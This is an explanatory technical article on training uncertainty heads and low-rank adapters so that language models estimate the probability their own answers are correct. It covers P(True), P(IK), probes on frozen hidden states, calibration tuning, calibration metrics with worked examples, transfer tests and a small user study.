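# Training language models with uncertainty heads and adapters to predict their own errors

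## What it means to train a model to predict its own errors

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so the text gives readers little warning of a mistake. Since about 2022, researchers have tried to provide that warning by having a model answer many questions, marking each answer right or wrong, and training a small extra component on the marked answers to estimate the chance that a new answer is correct, written P(correct). The component may be an uncertainty head, a small network that reads the model's internal signals, or an adapter, a small set of extra weights inside the model.

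A program can show an answer that the model rates 95% likely to be correct, and send one rated 40% to a person or to a slower, more expensive model. But these estimates have to stay accurate on questions unlike those in the training set, and the training should not make the answers worse. The main systems of this kind date from 2024 to 2026. Their published tests use open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) of at most 70 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the methods would work on the largest commercial models.

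### Why the probability of a sentence is a poor guide to its truth

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying together the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole sentence. For multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, something close to this product can serve as P(correct). *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, found that large models' probabilities over lettered options were well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the options given a probability of 70% were right.

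Whole sentences are harder, partly because the same fact can be phrased in many ways. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" at probability 0.5, "It's Paris" at 0.4 and "London" at 0.1. The first two answers mean the same thing, so that meaning has a probability of 0.9, although no single sentence gets more than 0.5. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) compares this to adding a synonym of an existing option to a multiple-choice test. A sensible model would split its probability between the two, so each would look less likely than the original option did.

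A sentence's probability also shrinks roughly exponentially with length, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. At 0.9 per token, a five-token answer has probability 0.59 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, regardless of content. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reports that OPT-6.7b, an open model from Facebook, assigned the true sentence "H2O is water, which is essential for humans" a probability about 400,000 times lower than the false "Humans don't need water". Misspelling Kevin Durant's surname in a true sentence about his profession cut the sentence's probability by a factor of more than a hundred billion.

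Averaging the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them reduces the bias against long answers, but *Language Model Cascades* (2024) points out that it can over-correct and make short answers look worse than they should. Both the sum and the average can also hide one very uncertain token in an otherwise predictable sentence, and that token may be the name or date that determines whether the answer is true. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) cites evidence that length-normalised scores still align poorly with output quality. Kapoor and colleagues tried perplexity, a length-normalised score, on an open-ended version of MMLU (an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects). Perplexity generally failed to predict which answers were right, and it did not improve as the models got stronger.

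A better repair is to combine phrasings that mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers to the same question, group them by meaning, and add up the probability in each group. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets and found that, in models that had only been pretrained, the summed probability of the most common meaning was well calibrated. But reinforcement-learning instruction tuning, which turns such a model into a chat assistant, broke the calibration, and so did chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Most people now use language models under these conditions.

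Sampling is also slow, since each question needs perhaps ten answers plus comparisons between them, though Kuhn and colleagues note that the comparisons take little compute relative to generation. Samples can also agree on a wrong answer, since a model that has learned a common misconception may well repeat it ten times out of ten. The reason to learn P(correct) from graded answers is that the grades show which of the model's confident answers were wrong, which resampling cannot do. Kuhn and colleagues object that these labels are specific to a task, that training takes extra effort, and that the trained predictors of the time seemed unreliable away from their training data.

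### Generate, grade, train

The method has changed little since 2022. Researchers have the model answer questions with known answers, label each response correct or incorrect, and store it with its label as a graded answer. They then train a binary classifier to predict the label from what the model computes while reading or writing the answer, and test the classifier on questions kept out of training.

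Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but free-text answers are harder because the grader should accept "NYC" for "New York City". Kapoor and colleagues compared automatic graders with human ones on five MMLU subjects. Searching the model's response for the reference answer gave accuracy estimates that differed from the human estimates by 16.8 percentage points on average. The difference fell to 8.7 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the grader and 4.5 with GPT-4. The classifier learns the grader's remaining errors too, because the grader's labels are its only information about which answers are correct.

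The usual training loss is cross-entropy. If the classifier outputs a probability p that the answer is right, the loss is −log p when the answer is right and −log(1 − p) when it is wrong. At p = 0.9, the loss is 0.105 for a right answer and 2.303 for a wrong one, so a few confident mistakes can add more to the total loss than many correct predictions.

This loss is what makes the output a probability and more than a score. Consider all the answers that present the classifier with the same input, and let q be the share of them that are right. The expected loss and its slope are:

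L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

L′(p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The slope of the expected loss is negative while the output p is below q, the true frequency of being right, and positive once p is above q, so the expected loss is lowest when p equals q. Nakkiran and colleagues prove a related result, that a language model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment from a certain simple family would lower its loss. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%, lowering that confidence would reduce the loss. They argue that ordinary pretraining should already make such easy improvements.

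The derivation concerns expectations, but training uses a finite sample in which most inputs occur only once, so the observed frequency for a single answer is either 0 or 1. A classifier flexible enough to tell all its training answers apart can keep lowering its training loss by pushing its outputs toward those extremes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) observed this in image classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. While a 110-layer network was overfitting to cross-entropy, its test error fell from 29% to 27%, so it picked the right class more often even as its probabilities on test images got worse.

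A change of task breaks a different step of the argument, because q describes only the training questions. Suppose some pattern of internal signals accompanies right answers 80% of the time in trivia. The same pattern might accompany right answers only 40% of the time in algebra, but a classifier that uses only the pattern will still output 0.8, no matter how much trivia data it was trained on.

### Where the trainable weights go

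As a model processes text, each layer turns each token into a hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers. The design that needs the least compute keeps the model frozen, meaning its weights do not change, and trains a probe on the hidden state, often at the last token of the answer. A probe is a linear classifier or a small network. A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 weights to learn. Larger heads also sit on a frozen model but use hidden states from many tokens and layers, or the attention weights that record how much each token draws on earlier ones, as in the later claim-level heads. Freezing the model leaves its answers unchanged, but it also limits a head to information that the model already represents in a form the head can read.

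An adapter relaxes that limit by changing the model's own computation. The usual type is the low-rank adapter, which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced as a way to fine-tune large models with less compute and memory. Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that for an input x the layer computes Wx + BAx. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. A rank-8 adapter for it has a 4096 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 4096 matrix, which together have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the original. The method assumes that the change a new task requires is simple enough to express in those eight dimensions. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins training identical to the base model (the model before any training for error prediction), and subtracting BA later restores the base model. On GPT-3,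 which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank-4 adapters on two kinds of attention matrix and reduced the file for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

The drawback is that the weights that produce the error estimate now also influence what the model writes. Developers can switch the adapter off while the model answers and on only while it scores, which usually costs a second pass over the text. Alternatively they can leave it on and add a KL penalty to the loss. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

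KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t.

The KL divergence is zero when the adapted model gives next tokens the same probabilities as the base model, and it grows as their predictions differ more. It also depends on which model comes first. If the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the adapted model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.37 with the base model first and 0.51 with the adapted model first. Kapoor and colleagues, whose calibration tuning uses a penalty of this kind, explain that putting the base model first pushes the adapted model to assign probability to everything the base model might write. With the adapted model first, it can keep the penalty low by producing only one of the base model's likely outputs.

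### Calibration and discrimination on ten answers

Suppose an estimator scores ten answers. It gives six of them 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other four 0.3, and one of those is right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. The 60% of answers given at 0.9 confidence were right 67% of the time, a gap of 0.233. The 40% given at 0.3 confidence were right 25% of the time, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.233 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.16.

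AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Five correct and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 12 of them, the two tie in 11, and the wrong answer scores higher in 2, so the AUROC is (12 + 5.5) / 25 = 0.70.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower is better, and the score here is 0.242.

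Relabeling 0.9 as 2/3 and 0.3 as 1/4 leaves every answer in the same group. For comparison, the bottom row of the table shows an estimator that gives every answer 0.5.

| Estimator | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.242 |
| 2/3 and 1/4 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.208 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties. Relabelling made the estimator perfectly calibrated without improving its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the constant 0.5 is also perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting answers. The Brier score combines the two properties, so it is a reasonable single summary, but it doesn't show which of them is at fault. Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on how predictions are grouped. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, while Guo and colleagues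 use fifteen bins of equal width, so ECE figures from different papers are only loosely comparable.

Some of the later systems report PR-AUC, which treats errors as the positive class. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that get flagged. Flagging the low-scoring group in the example catches three of the five errors at a precision of 0.75, and flagging everything catches all five at 0.5. Averaging these precisions, weighted by the recall gained at each step, gives a PR-AUC of 0.65. This figure is hard to interpret without the error rate, because random flagging scores about the same as the error rate. Half the answers are wrong here, so random flagging would score 0.5 and a PR-AUC of 0.4 would be worse than chance. The same 0.4 would be respectable in a dataset where 5% of the answers are wrong, since random flagging would score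 0.05.

The kind of relabelling shown in the table can be done after training, given some held-out graded answers. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw output by a single number, T, before converting it to a probability. A temperature of 2 turns a probability of 0.9 into 0.75. This never changes the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective. On one 110-layer image classifier, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression, a more flexible method, cut it only to 5.0%. Kadavath and colleagues found that a temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of a model fine-tuned on human feedback, on three different evaluations.

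In the ten-answer example, the 0.9 has to move toward one half and the 0.3 away from it, and temperature scaling can't do both with a single temperature. Isotonic regression can, because it fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the steps to minimise squared error. On these ten answers it would return 2/3 and 1/4. It needs more data than temperature scaling to do this reliably, and it sometimes merges neighbouring scores into ties. Both methods assume that the held-out answers resemble future ones.

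### P(True) and P(IK)

In a 2022 paper, Kadavath and colleagues both asked models about their own answers and trained models to predict their own success. They used Anthropic's in-house models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters.

P(True) needs no training. The model is shown a question and a proposed answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the probability it assigns to "(A)" is the estimate. These estimates separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, mathematics problems and code, and larger models separated them better in almost all cases. Without examples in the prompt, the estimates were poorly calibrated and close to 50%. Adding twenty examples corrected much of this. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers than for short ones.

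P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the trained version. It is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it will answer correctly. For each question, the researchers sampled 30 answers and graded them. If 20 were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know", so that yes-or-no labels could teach the value 2/3. A new output, the value head, produced the estimate at the last token of the question, and cross-entropy training updated both the head and the entire model. The lighter methods that followed leave most or all of the model unchanged.

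The researchers trained one 52-billion-parameter version only on trivia questions from TriviaQA, and another on trivia, arithmetic, Python functions and LAMBADA, a task of predicting the last word of a passage. They trained neither version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test task | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on trivia only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
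|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

Arithmetic shows most clearly that an estimator can rank questions well and still be poorly calibrated. The trivia-trained version had an AUROC of 0.928 on arithmetic, but its Brier score was more than four times that of the version that had seen arithmetic. On LAMBADA its scores were uniformly low, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 one would get by answering 0.5 every time. The model failed most GSM8K problems, so an estimator could get a good Brier score there by giving low scores to every answer. Training on four tasks improved the GSM8K AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752, although neither version had seen that task, but it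 also turned an underconfident estimator into an overconfident one. Overall, ranking transferred in part to new tasks, while calibration often did not.

Some of the transfer results were more encouraging. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model estimated an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training set had contained no such articles.

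P(IK) could mostly reflect how hard a question is in general, rather than what this particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture but different pretraining data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only model A got right. P(IK) therefore carries some information specific to each model, but a difference of about six points is small, and general difficulty probably accounts for much of what the head learned.

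### A classifier on frozen hidden states

Azaria and Mitchell, by contrast, kept all of the model's weights frozen. They gave the model true and false statements, recorded the hidden state at the final token, and trained a small network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units to label each statement from that state. Their dataset had 6,084 sentences on six topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. Most were built from tables, such as the true statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and a false version with 34 in place of 1. They always tested on a topic left out of training. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing. The same classifier reached 54% on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the result seems to depend on something in the larger models' hidden states.

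These were mostly statements that people had assembled, though, and predicting a model's own errors means classifying text the model wrote. In a further test, the researchers had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual sentences, of which three human judges labelled 48.6% true. Accuracy fell to between 56% and 64% depending on the layer, and the classifier labelled about 70% of the sentences true. The best layer still had an AUROC of 0.76. When the researchers used 30% of the sentences to reset the cut-off between true and false, it moved from 0.5 to about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The classifier could still partly rank the model's own sentences by truth, but its probabilities were no longer reliable. The best layer also changed, from the 20th to the 28th, and Azaria and Mitchell admit they have no good explanation for this. Anyone without labelled examples from the new setting would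 have had to guess both the layer and the cut-off.

It is also unclear what the classifier had learned. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rebuilt it, tested it on altered versions of the statements, and concluded that such representations of truthfulness rely on superficial resemblance. Training on a model's own graded answers at least removes the mismatch between tidy written statements and the text the model produces.

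## Calibration tuning with a thousand graded answers

Calibration tuning trains a low-rank adapter on a model's own graded answers. It then asks the adapted model whether a given answer is right and uses the probability of "yes" as P(correct). The method is a compromise between retraining a whole model, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK), and training a small classifier on a frozen one, as Azaria and Mitchell did.

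*Calibration-Tuning* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) was the first version of this study, from a workshop in March 2024. It used LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, and trained only on multiple-choice questions. The full study, from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year, added free-text answers, a comparison of three designs and an experiment with human users. Later adapter-based systems followed its pattern. Its six models were LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B (from the French company Mistral AI), plus the chat version of each.

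### Collecting and grading the answers

The training questions came from 16 public benchmarks, including tests of school science (ARC, SciQ), everyday common sense (PIQA, HellaSwag), reading comprehension (BoolQ, MultiRC) and whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI). The researchers sampled about 20,000 questions and held out 2,000 graded answers for temperature scaling. Their main tests used MMLU, which was not one of the 16, so even those results involve some transfer to unfamiliar questions.

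A program can grade a multiple-choice answer just by comparing its first token with the correct option. For open-ended questions, the researchers removed the options, let the model write an answer, and gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the question, the reference answer and the model's response. They presented the response as a student's work and asked for a yes or no. They told the grader to overlook small differences in formatting but to fail a student who gave two different answers. This grader can catch mistakes that a text search would miss. For example, if the question asks for the word for moving quickly on foot and the reference answer is "run", the response "a bank run" contains the right string but is wrong.

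GPT-3.5's accuracy estimates differed from the human ones by 8.7 percentage points on average, about half the gap for text search, but the difference varied widely by subject. It was 2.3 points in philosophy and 14.8 in both anatomy and elementary mathematics, where text search did slightly better, at 13.3 and 12.4 points respectively. GPT-4 was within four points of the humans in four of the five subjects but 14.5 points off in philosophy. The researchers still used GPT-3.5, to save time and money.

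These figures compare the overall accuracy in each subject, so they can understate how often the grader misjudges individual answers. A grader that wrongly passed ten answers and wrongly failed ten others would show no difference. GPT-3.5 also graded the open-ended test answers, so the open-ended results measure agreement with GPT-3.5. An estimator could match those grades perfectly and still be several points too high or too low by human standards.

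### Three designs

Each design takes a question and the model's proposed answer and outputs P(correct). The simplest, Probe, runs both through the frozen model and feeds the last layer's hidden state to a small neural network. Training changes only that network.

The LoRA design keeps the small network and adds low-rank adapters to the language model, so training can change the hidden states as well as how the network uses them.

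LoRA + Prompt keeps the adapters and drops the extra network. It adds a question after the answer, "Is the proposed answer correct?", with the options "(i) no" and "(ii) yes". The adapted model then assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the estimate uses two of them:

P(correct) = p(ii) / (p(i) + p(ii))

If "ii" has probability 0.6, "i" has 0.2, and unrelated tokens share the remaining 0.2, then P(correct) is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. In the workshop version, Kapoor and colleagues explain that using only these two tokens stops probability from spreading to unrelated ones. The training loss is cross-entropy on the reply that matches the grade. To get P(True), Kadavath and colleagues ask a model essentially the same question without training it on the reply.

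Comparing Probe with LoRA shows how much the adapters add, and comparing LoRA with LoRA + Prompt shows how much posing the problem in words helps. But Probe may be weaker than necessary because it reads only the last layer, and Azaria and Mitchell got their best results from earlier layers. A poor result for Probe is therefore good evidence against last-layer probes but weaker evidence against probing frozen models in general.

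The adapters had rank 8 and a scaling constant of 32, so LoRA multiplied their corrections by 32/8 = 4. To save memory, the researchers stored each of the base model's weights in 8 bits. They trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 32 examples, which is 320,000 examples in total, or about 16 passes over a dataset of about 20,000 answers. The learning rate warmed up to 0.0001 and then decayed. Each run took one to three GPU-days.

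### The penalty for drifting from the base model

Sixteen passes give an adapter plenty of opportunity to memorise its training answers. They also give it time to change how the model writes. Kapoor and colleagues added a penalty against this second effect, which made the full loss:

L = −log p(correct reply) + κ · JSD(P‖Q)

Here P is the base model's distribution over next tokens and Q is the adapted model's. The constant κ sets the strength of the penalty, and the workshop experiments used κ = 1. The penalty applies only to the tokens of the target answer, not to the yes-or-no reply.

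The NeurIPS paper labels the penalty "KL" in its main text, but its appendix specifies the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is built from two KL divergences, each measured against the average of the two distributions, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

In the earlier example, where the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the adapted model gives them 0.5 each, the average distribution is 0.7 and 0.3. The two KL terms are 0.116 and 0.087, and their mean, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0.10. Unlike KL divergence, it stays the same when the two models swap places, and it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69. Kapoor and colleagues report that they chose it because it worked better than KL in either direction, and they say it isn't obvious which behaviour one should want from a language model.

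The penalty greatly improved calibration. Averaged over the six models, ECE was 29.9% without it and 10.8% with it. AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716.

Without the penalty, the estimator ranked answers about as well, but its probabilities were far off. This is a little surprising, since the penalty doesn't act on the reply that supplies the estimate. One plausible explanation is that the penalty limits how far the adapter can move from the base model, which leaves less room to memorise the training answers. The pattern resembles the overfitting to cross-entropy that Guo and colleagues saw in image classifiers. If so, the penalty is worth having even when the adapted model never writes an answer.

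### Multiple-choice results

In the workshop experiments, Kapoor and colleagues first instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on some of their datasets, which raised its accuracy on multiple-choice MMLU from 31.4% to 49.3%. The ECE of its probabilities over the answer options also rose, from 13.8% to 22.7%, though they warn against comparing the two ECEs directly because the accuracies are so different. They then used the remaining datasets for calibration tuning.

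| Method, on instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 7B | ECE on multiple-choice MMLU |
|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 22.8% |
| The same, with a temperature fitted on other benchmarks | 31.0% |
| The same, with a temperature fitted on MMLU training questions | 12.5% |
| Contextual calibration | 29.9% |
| Linear classifier on frozen last-layer hidden states | 20.3% |
| Asking whether the answer is correct, without calibration tuning | 15.3% |
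| Calibration tuning | 12.1% |

Contextual calibration replaces the question with an empty input such as "N/A", finds the correction that makes all the options equally likely, and applies the same correction to the real question. This removes a model's bias toward certain options, but here it made calibration worse than using the uncorrected probabilities.

Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, brought ECE to within half a percentage point of calibration tuning when fitted on MMLU's own training questions, but it made calibration worse when fitted on questions from other benchmarks. Calibration tuning's main advantage in this table is that it reached 12.1% without any MMLU questions. Someone who already has graded answers from the target task and only needs calibrated probabilities for multiple-choice questions could get most of the benefit by fitting a temperature.

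But calibration tuning also seems to have improved the ranking of answers, which temperature scaling can't do. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the yes-or-no replies were correct 53.0% of the time before tuning and 64.0% after. Since the model answered 49.3% of the questions correctly, replying "no" every time would have scored 50.7%. The untuned replies were barely better than that. The tuned replies were clearly better but still misjudged more than a third of the answers.

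The gains were uneven across the 57 MMLU subjects. ECE improved on 39, and the accuracy of the yes-or-no reply held steady or improved on 52.

The choice of training questions also mattered slightly. Reusing the instruction-tuning data for calibration tuning raised ECE from 12.1% to 13.2% but hardly changed the accuracy of the replies. A likely reason is that a model does unusually well on questions it has trained on, so its graded answers to them overstate its accuracy on new ones. Questions the model hasn't trained on are therefore a better choice, although they are hard to identify when its training data is secret.

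### Free-text results

The workshop experiments also included open-ended questions, using an adapter for LLaMA-2 13B-chat trained only on multiple-choice answers. ECE improved on all but one of the 57 subjects, which looks better than the multiple-choice result, though on some subjects the accuracy of the yes-or-no reply stayed low or got slightly worse. Kapoor and colleagues say that part of the improvement came from more cautious probabilities, without a good ability to identify the topics where the model lacked knowledge.

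The NeurIPS study therefore trained on open-ended answers as well and reported AUROC alongside ECE. It compared the three designs with several ways of getting a confidence estimate without training:

- Perplexity, which generally failed on open-ended answers.
- A zero-shot question, a version of P(True) that compares the unadapted model's probabilities for the words "True" and "False".
- Stated confidence, which asks the model to write a probability as text. The researchers recorded 0.5 whenever they couldn't extract a number from the reply.
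- Sampling, which draws ten more answers and adds up the length-normalised likelihoods of those that mean the same as the original answer, as a share of the total.

The zero-shot question and stated confidence usually gave poorly calibrated estimates. Among the LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral models, more accurate models were no better calibrated when asked this way. Their AUROC rose slightly with accuracy, but even the best untuned model scored far below the worst of the tuned models, LLaMA-2 7B. Stated confidence ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained designs, but it stayed poorly calibrated even after temperature scaling.

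Sampling, by contrast, could be well calibrated but was very weak at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The good calibration fits Nakkiran and colleagues' later finding that pretrained models are often calibrated over meanings. The researchers admit that they chose the sampling settings arbitrarily because a search would have taken too much compute, so a tuned version might have done better.

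The trained Probe design beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but good performance on open-ended questions required both the adapters and the question posed in words. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that training through the model's features is necessary for good performance. The experiment supports this for the last-layer probe they built, but it doesn't rule out that a frozen model could perform well with a larger head that reads more layers or more tokens.

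Kapoor and colleagues suggest a reason why untuned models might never become well calibrated. A language model learns to imitate human writing, and people are often poorly calibrated about unfamiliar subjects, so a perfect imitation would reproduce their misplaced confidence. Pretraining should encourage calibrated probabilities for individual tokens, but that doesn't ensure a model will give a sensible number when someone asks how confident it is. The argument seems right, but it applies less clearly to chat models, whose later training could reward or punish expressions of confidence. The experiments used models that are now far behind the best available, so they can't show whether prompting still fails as badly.

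An AUROC of 0.716 is useful but modest. Suppose a model answers 40% of its questions correctly, and the scores of its right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. With this AUROC, keeping only the higher-scoring half of the answers would raise accuracy from 40% to about 55%, and roughly a quarter of the discarded answers would be correct. The scores could help a person decide which answers to check first, but the kept answers would still need checking.

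Unlike sentence probabilities, the tuned estimates had no consistent relationship with the length of the answer across the MMLU subjects.

The published ECE figures for the three designs and the untrained methods all include temperature scaling on the held-out answers. An adapter's raw output could have a higher ECE, though its AUROC would be the same. Scaling could also have hurt some of the untrained methods, since a temperature fitted on other benchmarks raised the ECE of option probabilities to 31.0% in the workshop experiments. Calibration tuning had an ECE of 12.1% in those experiments without temperature scaling, using the probabilities of the two reply tokens directly, so the method doesn't depend entirely on scaling, at least for multiple-choice questions.

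### How many graded answers it takes

To find out how much data the method needs, Kapoor and colleagues trained adapters for the three chat models on 200 to 20,000 graded answers and tested them on open-ended MMLU. About 1,000 answers were enough to beat both the zero-shot question and sampling. More data kept improving ECE and AUROC, but the gains slowed after about 5,000 answers, and they describe 1,000 as almost as valuable as 20,000.

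This result matters most in fields where grading requires an expert. A hospital or law firm could plausibly have specialists grade a thousand answers, but would struggle to get twenty thousand graded. However, the experiment drew its examples from a mixture of general benchmarks with known answers, so it doesn't show that a thousand answers from one narrow speciality would work equally well, or that the resulting estimator would work outside that speciality.

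The threshold is also measured against weak baselines. The sampling method ranked answers poorly and the zero-shot question was badly calibrated, so an estimator could beat both and still be too unreliable to act on. The thousand also counts only the answers used to train the adapter. Temperature scaling needs separate graded answers, and the full setup held out 2,000 for it. Fitting a single temperature probably takes far fewer, but a small project should still set some aside, along with enough others to test the finished estimator.

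The method probably needs so few examples because the base model already has information about which answers are plausible. Training mostly has to connect that information to the words "yes" and "no", rather than teach the adapter the subject matter. Kapoor and colleagues tested an alternative explanation, that the adapter simply learns which kinds of question are hard, and found that difficulty alone could not account for the results.

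### Separate weights for answering and scoring

In the recommended setup, the adapter is on only while the model scores an answer, so the tuning can't make the answers themselves worse.

In the workshop experiments, leaving the adapter on throughout lowered LLaMA-2 7B's accuracy on multiple-choice MMLU from 49.3% to 47.0% and raised its ECE from 12.1% to 13.6%. Replies to the yes-or-no question were about as accurate as before, at 64.2% compared with 64.0%. So the penalty did not fully preserve the model's ability to answer, at least at the strength used. Kapoor and colleagues' claim that calibration tuning leaves accuracy unaffected is true only if the original model keeps writing the answers.

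ECE rises because the adapter learned to judge answers written by the base model, but it also changes what the model writes. Some of the adapted model's answers therefore differ from the kind of graded answers the adapter was trained on.

Switching weights takes some extra computation. A language model normally stores intermediate results for earlier tokens as it writes an answer, so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Those results come from the base weights, so the adapted model has to process the whole text afresh. It can do this in one parallel pass, which is much faster than writing the answer token by token and takes far less computation than sampling ten more answers. The adapted model needs little extra memory because it shares all of the base model's weights. The second pass and the switching could still be inconvenient for long documents or for a service that handles many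 users at once.

Kapoor and colleagues would prefer a single model that both answers questions and estimates its uncertainty without switching weights between the two tasks. They expect that this might require including uncertainty in pretraining or in the later training that turns a model into an assistant. But the model's answers would change during that training, so new answers would have to be graded repeatedly, whereas calibration tuning can use a fixed set of answers graded once.

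### Whether people use the estimates

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether people would act on these probabilities. They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and assigned about 20 to each version of the experiment. Each participant answered 60 multiple-choice MMLU questions. In the main versions, participants saw an answer from Mistral 7B Instruct, either alone or with a confidence score. The score came from the tuned model, came from the zero-shot question, or was a random number. Another group worked without AI assistance.

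An early attempt used GPT-3.5's answers from a previous study, which had selected questions that GPT-3.5 answered well in biology, computer science and foreign policy and badly in mathematics. Participants accepted the vast majority of the AI's answers, which was reasonable given how often the AI was right. Mistral's answers were more mixed in accuracy, so participants had more reason to consider the score.

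With informative scores, participants were more likely to adopt the model's answer when its confidence was high, and the difference was greatest with the tuned scores. They generally didn't adjust their decisions in response to random scores. Average accuracy changed little, however. The scores mainly helped the participants who performed worst, and the largest difference in accuracy was between having the model's answers and not having them.

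Several participants described using a cut-off. One automatically agreed with the model above 45% confidence and thought the question through below it, with a few exceptions. Another became comfortable with anything above 40%. For people who work this way, calibration matters as well as ranking. If answers rated 45% were right only 25% of the time, the first participant would accept many wrong answers even if the scores ranked the answers correctly.

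Participants also learned after every question whether they had been right. This probably helped them notice that random scores were useless and judge how far to trust the model without using the scores. Outside an experiment, people often never find out whether an answer was correct, so they might trust a meaningless score for longer or gain more from a good one. Kapoor and colleagues call the study preliminary, and the groups were too small to detect modest gains. If participants' accuracy varied with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a difference of less than about six points between two groups of 20 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

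## How far calibration tuning transferred and what the model had learned

Kapoor and colleagues tested their adapters on four changes from the training questions: new subjects, a new format, unanswerable questions, and a new task, writing programs. The adapters did fairly well on the first three. On programs, they ranked the model's work well by how likely it was to be correct, but their probabilities were far off. Further experiments examined what the adapters had learned from the graded answers.

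### New subjects

MMLU sorts its 57 subjects into humanities, social sciences, STEM and "other". The 16 training benchmarks have no such labels, so the researchers used a linear classifier to estimate them. It was trained on ten questions from each MMLU subject, each converted to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. By its estimate, the training benchmarks leaned much more toward STEM and the humanities than MMLU does, and included almost nothing from social sciences such as economics, sociology and government. LoRA + Prompt, which combines adapters with a question in words, still performed about as well on the social sciences as on the other groups.

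The estimate of the training mix is rough because the classifier was trained on only 570 exam questions and was then applied to material with no clear academic subject, such as HellaSwag's everyday scenes. The change of subject was also milder than it sounds, since the base model had presumably been pretrained on plenty of text about economics, and an MMLU economics question looks much like any other MMLU question. Averages over a dozen or more subjects can also hide failures in individual subjects.

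### New formats

To test transfer between formats, Kapoor and colleagues used adapters trained on multiple-choice answers to score open-ended ones, and vice versa. LoRA + Prompt did almost as well across formats as when the training and test formats matched. The trained estimators often did better than asking the model zero-shot, without this training.

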